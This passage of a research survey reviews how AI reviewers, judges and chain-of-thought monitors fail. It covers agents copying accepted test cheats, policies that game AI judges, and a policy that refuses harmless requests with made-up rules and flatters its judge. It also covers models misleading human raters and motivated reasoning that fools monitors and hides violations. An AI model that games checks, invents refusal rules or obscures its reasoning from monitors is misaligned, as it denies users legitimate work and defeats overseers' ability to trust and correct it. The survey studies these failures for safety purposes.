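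The second row of the table matters because a reviewer that never withdrew an objection would be wrong very often. Lin and colleagues studied why developers rejected 17,500 of CodeRabbit's review comments. Of those comments, they classed 43% as false positives, where the reported problem did not exist. Another 24% concerned a weakness that the developer had accepted on purpose, and 18% came down to personal preference.

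None of these studies gives both rates for an AI reviewer's own objections. That would require someone to judge whether each objection was valid and whether the reply answered it. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) introduces Rebuttal Bench, which tests whether models can make the second judgment, using published reviews of scientific papers. A model has to say whether the authors' response resolved each concern, partly resolved it, failed to resolve it or deflected it. Some responses are fluent but offer a weaker experiment than the reviewer asked for. In other cases, the human reviewer later said they were satisfied, but the instructions say not to treat this as proof that the response resolved the concern.

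A critic can also drop an objection without approving the work. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) distinguishes switching to a wrong answer under pushback from abandoning an answer without committing to another. A small Llama model abandoned 8% of its right answers in this way, against 1% for a small Qwen model. Llama looks clearly less stable when both kinds of change are counted (51% against 43%), but the two models are almost equal when only switches are counted. In a review loop where work goes ahead unless the critic objects, a critic that changes its objection to "unclear" lets the flaw through.

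### Models that review their own work

The critic and the author are often the same model, which may judge its own work leniently. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies that found that GPT-4 could recognize its own writing and that models tend to prefer text written by themselves or by closely related models. A stronger model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so this preference isn't necessarily a bias.

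Khullar and colleagues avoided this problem by having models rate the same piece of work in different settings. In one setting, the model saw a code change in a new conversation, as something a user had sent. In another, the model wrote the change and the user then asked for a rating. In a third, the model wrote and rated the change in a single reply.

When GPT-5 rated its own code changes in a new conversation, it gave a randomly chosen working change a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when it rated the code in the turn after writing it, and to 89% when it did so in the same reply. Ratings rose most for broken code, where strictness mattered. In one test with insecure code, models were five times as likely to approve a change when they had just written it.

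Telling a model that it had written the code usually moved its ratings by less than half a point out of ten. The leniency appeared instead when the code was in the model's own turns in the conversation, and letting the model reason longer did not consistently reduce it.

A developer could easily miss this by testing a reviewer only on another model's code. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code, its ratings were 99% accurate by the same measure, even when the conversation was arranged to make the code look like Claude's own. The developer would conclude that the reviewer worked well in any format, then see it do worse on its own code. Starting a new conversation for the review is a simple fix, at least in these short tests.

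Starting a new conversation may not prevent leniency when the critic has to read a long record of another agent's reasoning. In August 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published an investigation of a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents, in which it used AI to read about 1,300 transcripts. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) quotes the investigators as reporting that GPT-5.6 Sol would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" it was reviewing. This remark was an impression and did not include a rate. GPT-5.6 Sol is also an OpenAI model, so the cause could have been its similarity to the agents or just the effect of reading a long account from only their side.

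Hall and Thompson's own tests suggest that the problem doesn't affect every review. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best AI auditors caught nearly all cases of an agent cheating on a task and about 80% of cases of an agent hiding its abilities.

### Flaws that the critic names and still accepts

Some reviewers find the flaw and approve the work anyway, which is close to the domesticated critic described earlier. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 code changes written by AI agents. All had passed a standard set of tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. Each model reviewed every change at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work it does before answering.

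Every combination of model and effort accepted at least 45% of the wrong changes. Together, the nine combinations accepted wrong changes 290 times, and in 111 of those cases the reviewer identified the defect that made the change wrong in its comments. A developer who read only those comments would have thought the reviewer was working correctly.

For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required the behavior that the stricter tests checked, so a reviewer could fairly mention the problem and let it pass. AI models decided which comments counted as naming the defect, and no human checked their decisions. Shen's company makes software that uses this kind of review.

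Lowering the effort setting may also make a critic more lenient without retraining it. The largest model, Opus 5.5, accepted 67% of the wrong changes at low effort and 45% at high effort. At low effort, it ran no tests in about a quarter of its reviews. Without the 32 disputed changes, however, the evidence is too weak to conclude that low and high effort differ. If the difference is real, a team that lowered the setting to save money would get a more lenient reviewer.

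Repeating the review didn't help flawed work get through. Opus reviewed 20 of the changes a second time at high effort, each in a fresh session, and gave the same verdict every time. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the danger in resubmission comes from what differs between attempts.

### Scores that rise from round to round

When a model repeatedly revises its own work to score well with an AI judge, its scores can rise while quality does not, as Pan and colleagues reported in 2024. This doesn't require training, because the judge comments on what to change and then looks for those changes.

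A second judge that had no part in the revisions can help reveal the problem. *AppliedScientist* (2026), a system that revises research papers in response to an AI reviewer, tracks that reviewer's scores across rounds and compares them with an evaluation by a separate program, Stanford Reviewer. If only the first reviewer's scores kept rising, the revisions would probably be fitting whatever that particular reviewer scores highly. The comparison would not reveal flaws that both reviewers miss.

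In the *AppliedScientist* experiments, people also checked the objections that survived every round. Seventeen objections to the papers' ideas remained in the final reviews, mostly claims that earlier work had done something similar. Fourteen could be checked, and they cited 23 papers, all of which existed and supported the reviewer's point. So this reviewer could keep a valid objection through repeated revision, at least when it was hard to resolve by rewriting. The check did not cover objections the reviewer had dropped.

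Detailed comments help honest authors. In one experiment with 100 code changes that a reviewer had rightly rejected, the author fixed 8% when it saw only the verdict and 21% when it also saw an explanation. But fuller explanations can also help a flawed change get approved. *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (2026) examines this risk.

### How one verdict affects other agents

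A verdict can also influence agents whose work the critic hasn't reviewed yet. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, most of them running GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The rules prohibited code written to satisfy particular tests and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent that made the faulty test pass was therefore cheating.

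Agents exploited an automatic judge without any training. Working alone, they cheated 7% of the time. In teams, they could read a shared record of their teammates' code, which the judge had marked as accepted or rejected. The judge relied on the faulty test, so it accepted cheats and rejected correct programs. When the record showed an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work.

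Vaid then showed agents the same cheat with different labels. In one experiment, 96% copied it when it was marked as accepted. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% still copied it. Most agents also copied a cheat marked as rejected from the start.

Agents seem to treat acceptance partly as permission to cheat. Even with no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 that weren't told this. Agents can also learn from a cheat in the record how to pass a test that honest code can't pass, even if the cheat is labeled "rejected".

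In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and assigned the labels. It was strict, approving only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, went on to cheat. The reviewer would presumably have caught most of these new cheats too, but each one is another chance for it to approve a cheat by mistake, and an accepted cheat spreads much faster than a rejected one.

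Warnings from honest agents worked best before the cheat had been approved. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if it was marked as accepted. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more on new problems. Within one conversation, 70% of them cheated again on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so a new conversation removed most of the effect here too.

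Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Honest work could never pass in these experiments, which made cheating unusually tempting, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Vaid recommends that systems mark code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Deleting rejected cheats from the shared record might also stop them from spreading, but Vaid leaves that for future research.

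## Policies that learn to get wrong answers accepted

In Vaid's experiments, agents copied a cheat after reading that a judge had accepted it. A policy in training can learn a cheat without reading about it, because training reinforces whatever the judge accepts. Researchers have measured the extent of this on problems with known answers, where they can check the judge's decisions against the correct answers.

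### Rising scores, falling quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran the classic experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). Human ratings are expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimized a policy against one of the smaller models, and tracked both models' scores. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

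They plotted the scores against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, which measures how far the policy has moved. When they picked the best of many sampled answers instead of training the policy, the large model's score roughly followed

score = d(α − βd).

Here α sets how fast the score improves at first, and β sets how fast the smaller model's errors reduce that improvement. If α were 1 and β were 0.1, the score would peak at 2.5 when d reached 5 and return to zero when d reached 10. The curve for reinforcement learning has a similar shape. Larger reward models withstood optimization better, while the size of the policy made little difference across the two sizes tested.

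On a curve like this, training against a flawed score helps for a while. The policies that Ye and Benton and Kenton and colleagues trained also improved before they declined, but Zhou's policies never improved.

### Ninety-four percent accepted, twenty percent right

Zhou trained Qwen3 models on grade-school math, with one model as both policy and judge. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged them without a reference answer. When it accepted one answer and rejected another, training made the accepted one more likely relative to the rejected one. After two rounds, Zhou checked the policy's answers to 1,319 test problems against an answer key that had never appeared in a prompt or a reward.

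For the 4-billion-parameter model, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, averaged over three runs, while accuracy fell from 20.9% to 20.2%. The table applies the acceptance-rate formula from the second section to these results, scaled to 1,000 answers.

| | Right answers | Right, accepted | Wrong answers | Wrong, accepted | All accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 209 | 201 | 791 | 515 | 716 |
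| After training | 202 | 195 | 798 | 723 | 918 |

The second row's total is 0.202 × 0.965 + 0.798 × 0.906 = 0.918. This is slightly below the three-run average because it uses false acceptance rates from Zhou's most conservative run.

The whole increase comes from 208 extra wrong answers. After training, about 21% of the accepted answers were right, compared with 20% of all answers, so the judge's approval carried almost no information. The wrong answers it accepted after training were shorter on average than those it had accepted before. They were neatly laid out and contained arithmetic errors rather than gimmicks.

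The control experiment rules out the training algorithm as the cause. When Zhou rewarded answers for matching the answer key, accuracy rose slightly and the gap between acceptance and accuracy changed by less than one point.

The exploitation doesn't happen every time, though. Zhou repeated the experiment with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, using the same settings and five random seeds. The false acceptance rate rose from 54% to between 75% and 82% in three runs and didn't rise in the other two.

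The study's main limit is that Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the policy's reasoning. When the policy could reason normally, it got most of the problems right and the gap was much smaller. In one such run, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers, but there were few of them.

Difficult problems can keep accuracy low even when the policy is allowed to reason. Zhou gave a 1.7-billion-parameter model recent programming problems and let it reason at length, although a length cap cut off between 11% and 16% of its attempts. About 30% of its programs were right, and the same model, acting as judge, accepted 45% of the wrong ones. Zhou then had it write 16 programs per problem and kept the one it rated best. The share of programs that passed hidden tests barely changed, from 27% to 29%, but the gap between that share and the judge's acceptance rate grew from 20 points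 to 59. Zhou only selected among programs and did not train the model, but the result suggests that the danger arises when a model works near the limit of its ability, whatever keeps its accuracy low.

### Why more judges didn't help

To see whether a different judge would catch these mistakes, Zhou showed the 4-billion-parameter policy's answers to several judges that had not been used in its training.

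| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own judge | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers after training. Requiring Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma to agree was hardly stricter than using Llama alone. The three judges unanimously accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% after. If they had made their mistakes independently, those figures would have been 24% and about 47%. So the judges had similar weaknesses before training, and the policy didn't need to learn a separate way to fool each one.

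Zhou explains this by supposing that all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. Zhou proves that if a more plausible wrong answer is more likely to get past each judge, it is also more likely to get past a majority vote, a unanimous panel, or any other rule under which an extra vote to accept never counts against an answer. The proof depends on that assumption about the judges. The correlations between the judges' mistakes were moderate, from 0.29 to 0.38, so it may be possible to assemble a panel whose members make more varied mistakes.

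Using the panel's verdict as the reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%, but didn't change accuracy. A fourth judge, which had no part in the reward, also accepted more wrong answers, going from 56% to 85%.

Judges can also share unjustified doubts. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that a shared doubt can make a model trained on the judges' verdicts refuse to answer, and that combining the judges into a jury doesn't remove the doubt.

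Transfer between judges looked weaker in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, which measures how much of a judge's remaining resistance a policy has worn away:

h = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀),

where F₀ is the false acceptance rate before training and F is the rate afterwards. Wrong answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge hardly fooled a Llama judge, with h at 0.05 for one policy and below zero for the other. Wrong answers that had fooled stronger Qwen judges gave values from 0.07 to 0.36.

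The two studies' results are closer than they seem. The same formula gives 0.17 for Zhou's Llama judge, which is well inside that range, and 0.65 for the Gemma judge. The comparison is rough because the studies set their acceptance thresholds differently, but a developer's choice of second judge seems to matter a good deal.

### Making the judge answer first

One remedy is to make the judge commit to its own answer before ruling. Zhou's judge then accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when its instructions merely told it to solve the problem first. The judge could see the policy's answer in both cases, but when it had to commit first, its verdict depended on whether the two answers matched.

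Under this rule, a wrong answer gets through only if the judge makes the same mistake by itself. As long as the judge's answer doesn't depend on the policy's,

false acceptance rate ≤ 1 − judge's own accuracy.

The judge solved about 93% of these problems, so its false acceptance rate could be at most about 7%. In practice it was lower, because two solvers who both make mistakes seldom get the same wrong number. Without the rule, the rate was 71.9%, about ten times the 7% limit, so the judge can't have been solving the problems independently, whatever its instructions said. Zhou concludes that seeing the policy's answer biased the judge toward it.

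The remedy also worked when Zhou used it as a reward. The judge solved each math problem without seeing the policy's answer, and the policy earned a reward when its answer matched the judge's. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This stopped the exploitation, but the policy's accuracy stayed about the same.

However, the setup favored the remedy, because the judge solved 93% of the problems, while the policy, the same model with its reasoning suppressed, solved far fewer. A developer with a judge that good already has something close to an answer key. AI judges would be most valuable on problems they can't solve, but the remedy is weaker there. On the programming problems, committing to an answer first made the 1.7-billion-parameter judge worse, widening the gap from 59 points to 64, because most of the programs it wrote were wrong. It helped an 8-billion-parameter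 judge, but a gap of 23 points remained, and a 14-billion-parameter judge did no better. Debate, which gives the judge an objection to check, is one alternative for problems the judge can't solve.

### How much a better judge helps

If the judge's ability matters, a developer needs to know whether it should be good in absolute terms or relative to the policy. Kenton and colleagues expect exploitation to get worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* tried to separate the two possibilities by training small Qwen2.5 policies on grade-school math against judges of different sizes and families, in 12 pairings. The judges' weights were frozen, and they gave verdicts without writing out their reasoning.

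The table covers the smaller policy, which has 0.5 billion parameters and started at 33% accuracy. The second column gives the chance, before training, that the judge scored a random right answer above a random wrong one.

| Judge | Tells right from wrong | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted late in training | Policy's accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 76% | 43% | 99% | 2% |
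| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 74% | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 76% | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 83% | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 84% | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 84% | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89% | 16% | 47% | 33% |

With the weakest judges, the policy nearly lost the ability to solve the problems. Once a judge accepts 99% of wrong answers, the policy gains almost nothing by giving a right one. With the best judge, the policy's accuracy stayed where it started. Within each family the larger judge was harder to fool, but size was a poor predictor across families, as the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters show.

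Even the best judge, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, accepted some simple mistakes. In one case it accepted a wrong answer to a problem about pictures drawn by three children. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters correctly worked out that the children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

As a control, both policies were also trained with rewards from the answer key. This raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so it could learn from this kind of training and the fault lay with the judges' rewards. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even with the answer key, so its flat result with the best judge may be weak evidence about the judge. But its accuracy was still 32% after 150 steps with the answer key, so the judges' verdicts caused the falls to 2% and 9%.

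The study tested whether the relative gap between judge and policy mattered by comparing two pairings. One matched the smaller policy with a judge about six times its size, and the other matched the larger policy with a judge about five times its size. If the relative gap mattered most, the first judge should have resisted for at least as long as the second. Instead, it lost half of its resistance after about 26 steps, while the second judge, which was better in absolute terms, took 90. A second comparison gave the same result.

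Over all 12 pairings, better judges gave way less, with a correlation of −0.69. The correlation with the gap between judge and policy was weaker (−0.30) and could have been due to chance, but 12 pairings were too few to formally separate the two explanations. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it could solve nearly as many problems, so the study provides little evidence about the case that worries Kenton and colleagues.

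### When the reference judge is fooled too

Short stories and general requests have no answer key, so researchers usually follow Gao and colleagues and measure quality with a stronger model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where this method failed badly.

Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b as their reference judge. It scored answers to a wide range of requests on a scale from 0 to 9, and they trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict those scores. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately. Others learned from the reference judge's written reasoning as well as its scores, and reasoned before giving a score. The researchers then used each small judge to train policies for up to 1,200 steps.

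Most policies trained with judges that didn't reason followed a familiar pattern. They eventually got the highest possible score from the judge training them, while their score from the reference judge fell. With a larger training judge, the reference judge's score peaked higher and fell later, but it still fell.

With the reasoning judges, the reference judge's score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then much faster, and stayed high. From the scores alone, reasoning appeared to have solved the problem.

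Liu and colleagues then read the answers and found that the policy they examined most closely, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, had largely stopped doing what users asked. It refused harmless requests, justified the refusals with made-up rules, and added text meant to influence the judge, including praise for its own response. It did this consistently in the more than 100 answers they checked. They rewrote the reference judge's instructions to target this behavior, but the behavior still worked on the judge.

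The same policy also did well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark in which a different model, GPT-4.1, compares each answer with one from a baseline model. It scored 89.6% on creative writing, between Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%, but only 39.1% on hard prompts. Another policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, used a similar kind of deception and scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. Policies based on two Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark, so some of this success may be specific to Llama.

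Experiments that treat a stronger model's score as the truth, including Gao and colleagues' and Ye and Benton's, can detect a policy that fools only the weaker model. If the policy fools both models, the result looks like success. Zhou's answer key and hidden tests don't have this weakness.

### Why tests of the judges didn't predict this

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues tested how well each small judge agreed with the reference judge on 738 examples. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement.

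| Small judge | Agreement with reference judge | Reference judge's score for the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with scoring guides | 89.7 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned from scores alone | 85.1 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the reference judge | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the reference judge | 89.3 | Kept rising |

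The judge with the highest agreement led to visible exploitation. The two 4-billion-parameter judges were less than one point apart but had opposite results. A reader could not tell from any score in the middle column that the policies in the last two rows would learn to refuse harmless requests.

One reason is that the test answers came from models that nobody had optimized against these judges, so they included few, if any, of the strange answers that the policies later produced. Agreement on such a test is an average over common cases, but training can concentrate on a single rare mistake if exploiting it earns a high reward.

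Suppose a judge badly overrates one unusual type of answer, which makes up one in a thousand ordinary answers. A random test of 738 answers would contain no example of it about 48% of the time. If the test did contain one, the average would hardly change. But a policy writes more than a million answers over 1,200 training steps of the size Liu and colleagues used. It will produce the unusual type many times, get a high reward each time, and learn to produce it more often.

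The pattern in the last two rows may have a different cause. Only the judges that had learned from the reference judge's reasoning led to policies that fooled the reference judge. These judges may have also learned its weaknesses, so that the same answers fooled both them and the reference judge. This is a guess, but it would explain why two judges with nearly equal agreement scores gave such different results.

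A small test can also mislead if developers tune the judge on it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 code directories used to adjust its instructions, but 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

### Late jumps and quiet runs

Exploitation can also appear suddenly after a long stretch of normal training. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes an accidental case in which a small Qwen model's judged accuracy on a set of factual questions jumped from about 5% to about 95% at around step 400. Only 6.7% of the answers marked correct, or about 6% of all answers, contained the reference answer. The model's actual accuracy was roughly unchanged, but it had learned a style of formatting that the judge rewarded. Three other models and every other mix of rewards in the same project appeared to train normally.

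A short trial run can therefore be falsely reassuring, which matters for the most encouraging result, from *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026). The paper trained a policy with a judge designed to give accurate probabilities, so that about 70% of the answers it scored at 0.7 would be right. The policy's average reward never exceeded its true accuracy. The judge's probabilities were off by about 7 points on average, compared with 14 for a standard judge built on the same model.

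But each run covered only 25,600 answers, a small fraction of what Liu and colleagues' policies wrote before their scores rose sharply. The standard judge also tended to give right answers too little credit, so the result doesn't establish that accurate probabilities prevented exploitation.

In robotics, the judge is often a model that decides from images whether the robot has completed its task. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports an experiment in which training a robot policy on a learned reward model raised its success rate by 10.2 points, but also raised its rate of handling the wrong object by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's record of success produced no significant increase in wrong-object failures.

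In the same work, a judge's false acceptance rate also rose when the policy improved without being optimized against the judge. Some failures left an object hovering over a tray instead of resting on it. After the policy improved, a frozen judge accepted 50% of the remaining failures of this kind, up from 31%. More of them now had the object hanging below the tray's rim, and the judge accepted 148 of 160 such cases. As the second section describes, a policy that makes fewer obvious mistakes leaves behind the ones that are hard to see. This isn't exploitation, but a developer who relies on the judge still has to deal with it.

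### Can training fool people as well?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether policies trained on imitations of human judgment also become better at fooling real people. In one task, a model answered a two-choice question about a story of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a hard problem.

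For the story questions, the reward came from two models, one trained on people's general preferences between chatbot answers and the other on people's verdicts on arguments about these stories. For programming, Wen and colleagues observed that people checking programs typically wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

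They then hired 35 people to judge the story answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. The judges earned more for correct decisions and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

Approval rose by 6 to 14 points across the three setups, while correctness hardly changed. With the general reward model, people accepted 70% of wrong story answers after training, up from 47%. With the other reward model, they accepted 65%, up from 41%. Acceptance of wrong programs rose by 18 points. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't be due to the trained model failing on different questions.

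The trained models picked misleading evidence from the stories or invented it. Their programs contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for, were harder to read, and could pass the tests people wrote while being wrong.

Wen and colleagues present this as an unintended result of standard training. Other researchers later found problems in the code that make that hard to accept. During training, the policy received only about the first 480 tokens of each story. GPT-4o estimated that nearly nine in ten of these openings contained too little information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. So the policy usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognized it. When these researchers reran the original setup, the policy chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

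The critics then gave both models the full story, used a newer Llama model, and had the policy reason before answering. With the general reward model, accuracy rose above 70%, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of accuracy.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately left the story out of the reward model's input to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. They also said that shortening inputs was common in training software. Leaving the story out is a reasonable way to model hurried judges, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the policy, which then has little to learn except how to argue for a guess. Zhou's suppression of reasoning had a similar effect, but Zhou disclosed the restriction and measured what happened without it.

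The critics' rerun has its own gaps. When they restored the shortened stories but kept the newer model and the new instructions, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not reappear. The missing text therefore explains why the policy didn't learn to answer correctly, but it can't fully explain the original pattern. They also reran only one of the three setups.

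The flaws in the programming result are less serious. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have made the programs denser and harder to read. But most descriptions were complete, and a reward based on a couple of easy tests reasonably imitates a hurried reviewer.

The study shows that a policy can become better at fooling people when its training gives it little chance to be right, but not that ordinary training on human feedback usually has this effect. The study's critics didn't repeat the part with human judges, so nobody knows whether people would accept more wrong answers from the corrected model.

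## Justifications that improve while behaviour stays the same

The policies in the last section got wrong answers accepted by changing what they submitted. A policy can also keep doing what the critic objected to and change only the reasons it gives. If the new reasons satisfy the critic, it will object less even though the behaviour hasn't changed.

### The same flaw with a better explanation

Take the file function again, which opens files in "/safedir_old" as well as "/safedir". Suppose the policy submits the same code with a note saying that only an administrator can create directories on this server, so a similarly named one will never exist. With invented numbers, 100 submissions before training and 100 after it might look like this:

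| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions with the flaw | 40 | 40 |
| Flaws the critic objects to, reading code and note | 36 | 10 |
| Flaws the critic objects to, reading code alone | 36 | 36 |

The first row shows that the behaviour hasn't changed. The last row shows that the critic hasn't softened and that the flaws are no harder to spot, so the drop in the middle row must come from the notes. If the wrong answers themselves had come to look right, the critic would miss them even without the notes, and the last row would fall too.

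A convincing note is sometimes valid. If it's true that only administrators can create directories there, the code may be acceptable, and the critic should withdraw its objection. Lin and colleagues studied rejected CodeRabbit comments and found that developers often have reasons like this. Someone has to check whether the note is true and whether it answers the objection.

The table also can't show whether there was any intent to mislead, because training can reinforce such notes without it. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) borrow the term *motivated reasoning* from psychology, where it means reasoning toward a conclusion one already favors by exaggerating the points for it and downplaying those against it. They stress that such reasoning can accurately record how a model reached its answer and still mislead a reader.

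### Trained one way and told the other

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers use a second model, a *monitor*, to check this text for signs of misbehavior. Howe and Carroll tested whether motivated reasoning would get past such a monitor. They trained versions of Llama 3 8B to behave in a particular way, then gave each one written principles that required the opposite.

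| Training rewarded | Principles at test time asked for |
|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | Weighing the user's intent and avoiding harm |
| Recommending the safe option | The risky option |
| Recommending the risky option | The safe option |
| Recommending a reward now | A larger reward later |
| Recommending a larger reward later | A reward now |

In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 16 answers to every training question, and training favoured the highest-scoring answer over the lowest-scoring one. In the setting with harmful requests, another copy of Llama scored compliance from 1 to 10. In the other four settings, an answer earned 1 for recommending the rewarded option and 0 otherwise. Apart from a penalty for wrongly formatted reasoning, the scores depended on the model's behaviour, not on the quality of its justification.

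On about 60 test questions per setting, all five models went against the principles more often as training progressed. Howe and Carroll chart this trend but don't state the exact rates. The models worked through the principles one by one and reinterpreted them. One model argued that writing a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry and so raise awareness. Another, told to seek the greatest long-term benefit, recommended the immediate reward, reasoning that "I may not even need it in a year".

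The test instructions encouraged this to some extent. Except in the harmful-request setting, the model was told to give the answer it thought was right before going through the principles. When Howe and Carroll told the models simply to follow the principles, the models complied more often, but in most settings their compliance still fell as training went on.

To measure motivated reasoning, Howe and Carroll had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite read the principles, the question and the model's reasoning, then score that reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). The scores rose steadily in all five settings. One of the researchers also scored 50 examples from one setting. These scores matched Gemini's exactly in 27 cases and came within one point in 46.

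Howe and Carroll then used an untrained copy of Llama 3 8B as a monitor to judge whether each answer followed the principles, once with the model's reasoning and once without. They counted the violations that the monitor caught when it saw only the answer but missed when it also saw the reasoning. This number rose during training in every setting. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the monitor, it made this mistake in only 0 to 2 of the 60 or so cases, however long the model had trained.

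The rise in fooled cases with the small monitor is hard to interpret because Howe and Carroll report a count rather than a share of violations. Violations were becoming more common, so the count would have grown somewhat even if the reasoning had become no more persuasive. Howe and Carroll also ran each experiment only once, on one small model.

The study does show that a model's reasoning can win a monitor's approval for an action that the same monitor rejects when it sees the action without the reasoning, even though the monitor had no part in training. This differs somewhat from the case in the first table, because the objectionable action became more frequent and no critic had objected to it during training. But it means that a policy's reasons can mislead a critic even when the critic is kept out of the reward.

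Howe and Carroll worry that companies can't afford to run a large monitor on everything, and that a small monitor won't refer a case to a larger one if the reasoning has convinced it. Their comparison suggests a partial remedy. A developer could run the small monitor with and without the reasoning, and refer every case where the two verdicts differ. This would also refer cases where an honest explanation changed the verdict, but those are worth checking anyway.

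### Reasoning that never mentions the violation

A larger monitor can't help if the reasoning shows no sign of the problem. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models on tasks where the reward contradicted the instructions. In one task, the instructions set a word limit, but the reward favored exceeding it. In another, the model was supposed to write correct code but was rewarded for code that passed some tests and failed others. In the third, it was supposed to compare two answers fairly but received more reward for favoring Gemini's answer over Claude's.

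By the end of training, the models did what the reward favored 87% of the time, compared with 5% for models trained on a correct reward. A monitor that read the instructions and the reasoning flagged only 18% of the violations. In the word-limit task, the reasoning was mostly about staying within the limit, even when the answer was three times the limit. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

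Replacing the monitor with a much stronger one raised the detection scores only slightly, and not at all on the comparison task. Howe and Carroll's large monitor did well because it had a bad argument to read. Yan and Hewitt's monitor usually had no argument for the violation to read, and it couldn't see the answers, so it couldn't catch the long ones by counting words.

### When the reward penalizes suspicious reasoning

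If a monitor finds suspicious reasoning, a developer may want to penalize it in training. Baker and colleagues tried this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), the starting point for most later work. Zhou and Tao summarize the result in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026), writing that the penalty can remove the visible evidence of misbehavior faster than the misbehavior itself.

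To see why, suppose a program earns 1 point for passing a test and loses 0.8 points if its reasoning looks suspicious. Suppose also that cheating always passes, while an honest attempt passes half the time.

| | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Cheating, with reasoning that reveals it | 0.2 |
| Honest attempt | 0.5 |
| Cheating, with reasoning that satisfies the monitor | 1.0 |

With the penalty, honest work earns more reward than open cheating, but the third option still earns the most. A policy may settle on honest work if it never happens to try the third option, but it will learn to keep cheating if it does. Zhou and Tao cite other work from 2026 with the same result when the reward for reasoning conflicts with the reward for the outcome.

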